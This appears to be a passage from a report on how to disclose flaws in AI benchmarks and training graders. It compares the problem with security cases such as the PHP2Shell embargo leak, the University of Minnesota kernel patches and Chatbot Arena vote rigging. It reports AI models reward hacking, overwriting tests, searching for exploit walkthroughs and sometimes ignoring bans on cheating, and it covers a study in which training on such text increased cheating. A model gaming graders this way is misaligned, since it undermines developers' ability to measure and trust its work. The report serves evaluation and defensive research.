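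Nobody can run such an attack, so someone has to check the argument for it line by line. The model took a week to find the attack, and two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic was much more confident about another attack, on a weakened version of a cipher called LEA. This attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, and anyone can test it by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers that key.

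Neither result required an urgent decision. No deployed system used HAWK, and Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, before publishing. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK over its competitors. The other result did not affect full AES, so engineers had no reason to change anything even if the argument was correct. The month of checking was valuable to cryptographers, but nobody needed to wait for it before deciding whether to keep using AES.

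### A warning with the evidence withheld

The events of early December 2026 were very different, because the weaknesses affected cryptography in use and the public received no proof. On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the US government. The statement names no algorithms, and both companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

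Outsiders therefore have what this report would call a bare claim if it were about an evaluation flaw, though its sources are unusually well informed. The best corroboration came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. The agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not describe any check of the mathematics by his own staff, so his confirmation may not be fully independent of the American one.

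The companies' behaviour is also evidence. Both are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They would be unlikely to take on that expense for a weakness they didn't believe in.

The vagueness of the government's warning did some damage. Anthropic had published unrelated research on lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, on 30 November, and Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell on 2 December whether the warning referred to it. The official messages also differed in tone. A separate NSA notice, described in a Reuters report carried by the Korea Herald as *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), was much more alarming than the joint statement of the same day. On 3 December Geller (2026), in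 *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings had unsettled financial markets by the end of the week.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, tried to work out the secret from which algorithms the NSA told its users to remove. Valsorda inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier heard something similar from a source he trusted. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the change, which would make it cost more and take important systems offline.

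Even so, people could act on the warning, because the recommended response is to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, whichever older algorithm is weak. Governments had already ordered the move for other reasons. An executive order from June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important US government systems, and Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030. If the discovery turned out to be less serious than it sounds, organisations would have done necessary work a few years early. The public can reasonably accept much weaker evidence for a faster move than for an order to abandon an algorithm that has no replacement.

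If a laboratory announced that a popular benchmark was exploitable but refused to explain how, users would not know which scores to doubt or which other benchmarks had the same flaw. The maintainers could not fix the flaw, and users might have no better benchmark to switch to. Such a warning would justify re-examining the grader, but not withdrawing it.

### How far the comparison with AI evaluations goes

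GitHub's division between payment and repair would also work well for benchmarks. A maintainer could pay only for exploits that raise a score on an untouched copy of the benchmark, but credit anyone whose description leads to a fix. Impact is also easier to demonstrate on a benchmark than in ordinary software. A bug in curl may have no consequences, but running an exploit that passes 500 tasks without fixing anything shows its effect on the score. Outsiders can't provide this evidence for private graders because they can't run them. A laboratory that wants reports about those graders has to accept descriptions, at least from its own staff and contractors.

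The largest difference between software security and model training is who attacks. People attack software, and they must find the flaw, want to use it and risk getting caught. Most published vulnerabilities never attract an attack, so the Unreported grade often remains accurate. In training, the attacker is the model itself, which needs no motive because the training algorithm reinforces whatever earns a high score. A model that stumbles on an exploit once in 100,000 attempts on average has a 99% chance of finding it at least once in 500,000. A security team might reasonably ignore an attack that nobody has yet attempted, but a laboratory about to start a long training run should give little weight to the absence of past attacks, especially if one trick would work on many tasks.

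A laboratory, however, has much more control over its attacker than a bank has over the people who attack its website. It can read the model's transcripts, limit its tools, stop it halfway through a task or tell it not to cheat. In the Dreadnode study described earlier, a ban with a threat of automatic failure made cheating much rarer. These measures can limit cheating while someone repairs the grader, although a few models will ignore the instruction.

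Changing a benchmark's grader may also make old and new scores incomparable, a kind of problem that software repairs rarely cause. After a security update, curl still downloads the same file, so a policy of fixing every known bug mostly takes up maintainers' time. If a leaderboard lists 40 models and each costs $500 to rerun, every separate fix costs $20,000 in reruns, plus the cost of the repair. The curl policy suits a training grader much better, because nobody needs to compare last month's rewards with this month's. Laboratories could adopt it for their own graders even if public benchmarks have to save their fixes for the next numbered version.

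Finally, few benchmarks have a team like curl's seven maintainers. Academic groups build many of them for a paper and then move on. BenchJack, the automated auditor described earlier, reported 219 suspected flaws in ten benchmarks. At two hours each, assessing them would take one person about eleven weeks. Strictly requiring working exploits would shorten the queue for now, but curl found that this helps less once a model can write the exploit too. Public discussion of minor flaws may help more. A weak test in a coding benchmark doesn't put anyone's money at risk, so maintainers can usually discuss it openly, with more caution about ready-made exploit code. The laboratories that publish scores on the benchmark could do much of the assessment, since they have the staff, the models and a direct interest in the answer.

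## Harms from demonstrating a flaw, and ways to show it with less exposure

Auditors ran most of the exploits described so far on private copies of a benchmark, where a false score misled nobody. Testing an exploit on a system that other people are using can waste their time or corrupt their results. Publishing a working exploit also makes it available to anyone who wants to cheat, and perhaps to AI models that later train on the text.

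### Testing reviewers without their consent

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux kernel reviewers would notice deliberately faulty code. The official report on the incident, quoted in Machek (2021), *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, lists patches that the researchers sent to kernel developers under false identities. They had a reason for secrecy, since reviewers who expect a test will read more carefully.

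In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, asked his colleagues to stop accepting patches from the university. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then had to work out which of the university's past contributions it could trust. The board re-reviewed 435 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. At 15 minutes each, that would take about 109 hours. None of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

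The experiment therefore harmed the reviewers, as well as people at the university whose honest patches came under suspicion. The researchers apologised, but Kroah-Hartman replied that they had to take specific steps to regain the community's trust, according to It's FOSS. The University of Minnesota's computer science department called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The board recommended a guide to good practice for researchers, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

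Submitting forged patches to a live leaderboard would cause similar trouble. The maintainers would have to recheck every earlier entry from the team responsible, and users might meanwhile choose a model based on a false ranking. The Minnesota researchers could have asked one senior kernel developer for permission and told nobody else, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails.

### Simulating an attack on past votes

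Chatbot Arena ranks AI models using votes from visitors, who see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. An attacker who can tell which model wrote which answer can vote dishonestly. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured how well this attack would work, and they cast no false votes on the real site to do so.

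Min and colleagues used about 1.7 million past votes that the site had published, covering 129 models. They treated 90% as the existing record and the rest as votes that honest users cast during the attack. The obvious strategy, voting for the target model whenever it appears, is slow because the live site had more than 190 models, so any one of them appears in only about 1% of comparisons. Min and colleagues cite an estimate from a similar study by Huang and colleagues that raising a low-ranked model by one place this way takes more than 10,000 votes.

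A better strategy exploits the rating formula. If r_a and r_b are the ratings of models a and b, the formula estimates the chance that a beats b as

1 / (1 + 10^((r_b − r_a)/400)).

The site fits all the ratings to all the votes at once, so a vote between two models can change a third model's rating. Suppose a rival ranks just above the target, largely because of its wins over model X. Votes against X lower X's rating, which makes the rival's wins count for less and lowers the rival's rating too. Min and colleagues could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes by choosing every vote this way. In one simulation, they raised Phi-3-small by 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary new votes had raised it by one.

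The simulation shows how a given set of votes would change the ranking, but not whether the live site would catch the attacker. It also shows which defences are too weak. For example, if the site allowed 20 votes a day from each internet address, an attacker with ten addresses would need 50 days to cast 10,000 votes but less than three days to cast 500.

Min and colleagues told the operators about the threat in September 2024, months before publishing. Huang and colleagues, who also tested offline, worked with the site's developers on defences. The site already had bot detection and rate limits. Without waiting for anyone to rig the real leaderboard, the developers began adding logins and a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs.

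### How quickly attackers copy a public exploit

SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that attackers started using a public exploit within 48 hours "in 88% of cases", a figure from a security company's annual threat report. A reader could easily conclude that attackers use 88% of all published exploits.

The original figure covers only the attacks that CrowdStrike (2026) observed on flaws with a public exploit, 88% of which took place within 48 hours of the exploit's release. It excludes exploits that no attacker used. If researchers published 1,000 exploits and attackers used 50 of them, 44 within two days, the figure would be 88% even though only 4.4% of the published exploits were used that quickly. CrowdStrike's wording also doesn't make clear whether it counted flaws or individual attacks. If it counted attacks, one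 popular flaw could dominate the result.

A single Linux flaw provides better evidence of copying. A researcher published an exploit and technical details on 29 April 2026, the day the flaw became public. CrowdStrike saw widespread use of the exploit the next day. About 94% of the events in the first 24 hours involved people testing the public code, some of whom may have been defenders. But CrowdStrike also found activity linked to Belarus within about 20 hours.

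Attackers may not need exploit code to use a flaw. According to CrowdStrike's summary, two groups linked to China attacked a web application within 24 hours of the disclosure of a flaw in it, but CrowdStrike's press release counts the 24 hours from the release of an exploit. If the summary is right, a description of the flaw could have been enough. AI models can now often write an exploit from a description, so leaving out the code gives defenders less extra time than it used to.

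A published benchmark exploit is useful to developers who want a higher score and to models that can search the web during a test. In the Dreadnode study, models searched for walkthroughs of security challenges, and they could find an exploit file the same way. The damage is easier to undo than a theft, though, because a maintainer who keeps the submissions can search them for the exploit later and correct the scores.

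### The PHP flaws that leaked before the fix

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one to 2024, when a developer fixing another bug noticed the first signs of it. If a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as complete. The developers thought the flaw might be exploitable but found no concrete way to exploit it.

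The 2024 PHP bugs went unfixed partly because nobody could exploit them, which is the reason Whittaker (2026) gives in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. According to the PHP Foundation, every proposed repair also risked breaking existing programs, creating new ways to crash a server or requiring changes to many outside extensions. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work repeatedly stalled.

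The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and fixing it became the top priority for the foundation's security staff. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, counts 390 files in the fix. Testing a flaw before repairing it makes most sense when the repair is this large. Spending a few weeks trying to build an exploit in 2024 would have been a small effort compared with two more years of exposure, although the attempt might have failed without the AI tools Calif had in 2026.

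The developers planned to publish the fix on Thursday 22 October. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on the Tuesday, a forum user posted the flaws' identification numbers, supposed severity and affected versions. The user did not know about the agreement to keep quiet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif also published a video of its exploit by mistake. Early on Wednesday, the software distributor Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, released it to its own customers, and anyone could then study the fix to find the flaws.

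The PHP team moved its release forward by a day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, but Whittaker reports that defenders largely averted mass attacks.

It is unclear how much the leak helped attackers. The foundation says the video sped up attempts to write exploits, but it found no working exploit among those it examined on Tuesday evening. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, three days before the forum post, so the post could not have caused them. Chainguard's chief executive cited reports of attacks to justify releasing early, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (ericlbarnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up.

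The partial leak also misled defenders. Daubois found that the rumours were right about the danger but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated advice was to switch off a setting that mattered only for the other flaw. None of the articles Daubois read mentioned the developers' own first stopgap, which was to remove PHP's per-request memory limit so that an attacker could no longer choose when memory would run out.

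### Whether text about cheating teaches it

A public report of a flaw may end up in the next model's training data. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether training on such text could make a model cheat more. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two collections of fictional documents. In one, Claude always hacks its rewards when it gets the chance, and in the other it never does. Both discuss reward hacking without showing an example of it.

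The researchers continued training several models on one collection or the other. These are some of their results before any realistic later training:

| Behaviour and model | Before the documents | After "Claude cheats" | After "Claude never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
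| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Trying to overwrite a test, Haiku | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Reward hacking here includes mild behaviour, such as exaggerating a phone's features in a review, and one of the models showed no increase. Overwriting a test is closer to the exploits in this report. In the tasks where a model could do that, the prompt included the grading code, with comments that described its weakness, yet the model trained on "Claude cheats" tried to exploit it in fewer than one in a thousand attempts.

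Later realistic training as an assistant removed the worst effects, and test overwriting fell to zero or nearly zero. One version of that training left a rise in deceptive reasoning, from 0.1% to 1.5%. Slight increases in milder reward hacking also remained, although some could be due to chance.

In a less reassuring experiment, the researchers took models that showed little reward-seeking after later training and trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those trained earlier on the "Claude cheats" documents reasoned about reward much more often. The documents may therefore have left a tendency that ordinary tests did not reveal.

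*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on this work to argue that public descriptions of how AI could cause harm may make AI systems more likely to cause it. Leaving out exploit code would not remove that risk, because the documents in the experiment contained none.

A normal flaw report is much less likely to have this effect. The "Claude cheats" collection had 149.9 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the models trained on it three times at the end of their initial training. A 3,000-token report is about one fifty-thousandth that size. The collection also made claims about Claude's character, whereas a report that SWE-bench relies on a log the patch can alter contains no claims about whether models are dishonest.

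However, a model can learn how to cheat from such a report. In the later Anthropic experiment described above, a model that knew about hacks learned to use them once it trained on graders that rewarded them. An exploit is most harmful for a model to know while some grader still accepts it. Fixing the grader before publishing the details removes much of the danger, but a trick like the pytest hook may still work on other benchmarks.

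### Legal risk for outside testers

People who run an exploit on their own copy of an open benchmark rarely need anyone's permission. Testing a company's hosted model is riskier, but it is often necessary to find out whether the model uses a flaw unprompted. The terms of service may forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, and the company can close a tester's account. In the United States, the company could also threaten legal action under anti-hacking law.

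*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes ways to reduce this risk and make reports more useful. Testers would use a standard form to describe a flaw in an AI system. Companies would accept a wide range of reports and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every developer whose system might share the flaw. This would suit evaluations, since someone who finds that one benchmark accepts a forged log as real is unlikely to know every other benchmark that does.

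In 2026, protection for testers still depended largely on what each company chose to offer. In January, HackerOne published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research that companies can adopt. One company's promise does not bind another, so a tester has to read each company's rules.

### Five ways to limit exposure

A reporter can often show that a flaw is real without attacking a live system or immediately publishing an exploit. The main methods differ in who can check the result.

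| Method | What it proves | To whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private copy | The exploit raises the score on that version | The person who runs it | Computing time and access to the grader |
| Harmless marker | A submission can reach a protected part of the live system | The maintainer | Arranging permission |
| Private disclosure with a deadline | The exploit works, and how | The maintainer at first, everyone later | Users rely on a doubtful score in the meantime |
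| Third-party checker | The exploit works on a grader that may stay secret | Anyone who trusts the checker | Fees and time to agree on terms |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The reporter has a submission that passes undeservedly | Anyone who can run the verifier | Heavy computation and specialist work |

A private copy should be the default for demonstrating flaws in public benchmarks, but the live grader may differ from the code that outsiders can download. To test the live grader harmlessly, the maintainer can give the reporter a random phrase to insert somewhere that only the grader should be able to write. For SWE-bench, a submitted patch could print the phrase beside a test's name without changing the result. This would prove that the patch can alter the log, and it would add no false score to the leaderboard. The maintainer still has to check from the code that an altered log would change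 the score.

Private disclosure gives the maintainer the whole exploit to test a repair against. The PHP security team tries to reproduce each report before giving a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). This takes a lot of work, and the PHP Foundation says the team had worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or irreproducible reports since July. A publication date, often 90 days away in software security, stops a maintainer from postponing the repair forever.

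A flaw becomes harder to keep secret as more people learn of it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five people and about 39% with 50. PHP's developers had to involve several security companies and software distributors, and their flaw stayed secret for 70 days after Calif reported it. Repairing a benchmark usually takes only a few people, so a smaller group and a shorter deadline would be reasonable.

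A third-party checker is most useful when the suspected flaw is in a laboratory's private training grader. The reporter gives the checker the exploit, the laboratory provides the grader, and neither has to show its part to the other. The two sides should agree beforehand on what counts as success and what the checker may publish, or the laboratory could suppress an unwelcome result. The checker also needs enough skill to repair small errors in the exploit, or a failed run will prove little.

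A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Let G be the grader and V a stricter check that every honest solution would pass. The reporter proves that they know a submission x for which

G(x) = pass and V(x) = fail,

but keeps x secret. In a simple interactive version, someone without such an x has at most an even chance of surviving each round of questions. After 20 rounds, the chance of bluffing is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, produced proofs of this kind for flaws in real software, including Heartbleed, a famous bug in a widely used encryption library.

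To make the proof, the reporter has to translate the grader's run into a very long series of mathematical constraints. This is manageable for a short grading function, much harder for a container that runs a full test suite, and harder still when the grader is a large AI model. The proof also needs V, and a maintainer who has a good V can often add it to the grader. Even from a valid proof, the maintainer would learn nothing about where the fault is. For most benchmarks, a trusted checker would give users nearly the same assurance with much less work.

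A reporter can also easily establish who found an exploit first by publishing a hash of the exploit file and revealing the file later. This proves that the reporter had the file when the hash was published, but not that the exploit works.

### The case for publishing the exploit

With all of these methods, the public has to wait or trust someone, and a maintainer may easily dismiss an exploit that nobody else can see. The PHP problem stayed unfixed while the attack was theoretical and became urgent once several groups could run it. In the Sakana case, an outsider exposed the false speedups within days because the company had released its kernels. After the cryptography warning of December 2026, even experts had to guess which algorithms to worry about.

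Publishing the patches lets outsiders catch mistakes the auditor missed. Rajan caught the false exploits in the first version of the SWE-bench audit, but a less careful auditor might not have. Maintainers of other benchmarks can also try a published exploit on their own graders, which they could not do if it were reported privately to one maintainer.

These are good reasons to publish eventually, and for public benchmarks the wait can be short. An inflated score can usually be corrected, so there is less to gain from months of secrecy than there was with PHP. The reporter can give the maintainer the exploit at once and tell users which scores are in doubt, then release the code after the repair or on the agreed date, whichever comes first. More caution makes sense when one exploit would work on many training graders, because other labs may be training models with those graders and cannot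 easily undo what a model has learned.
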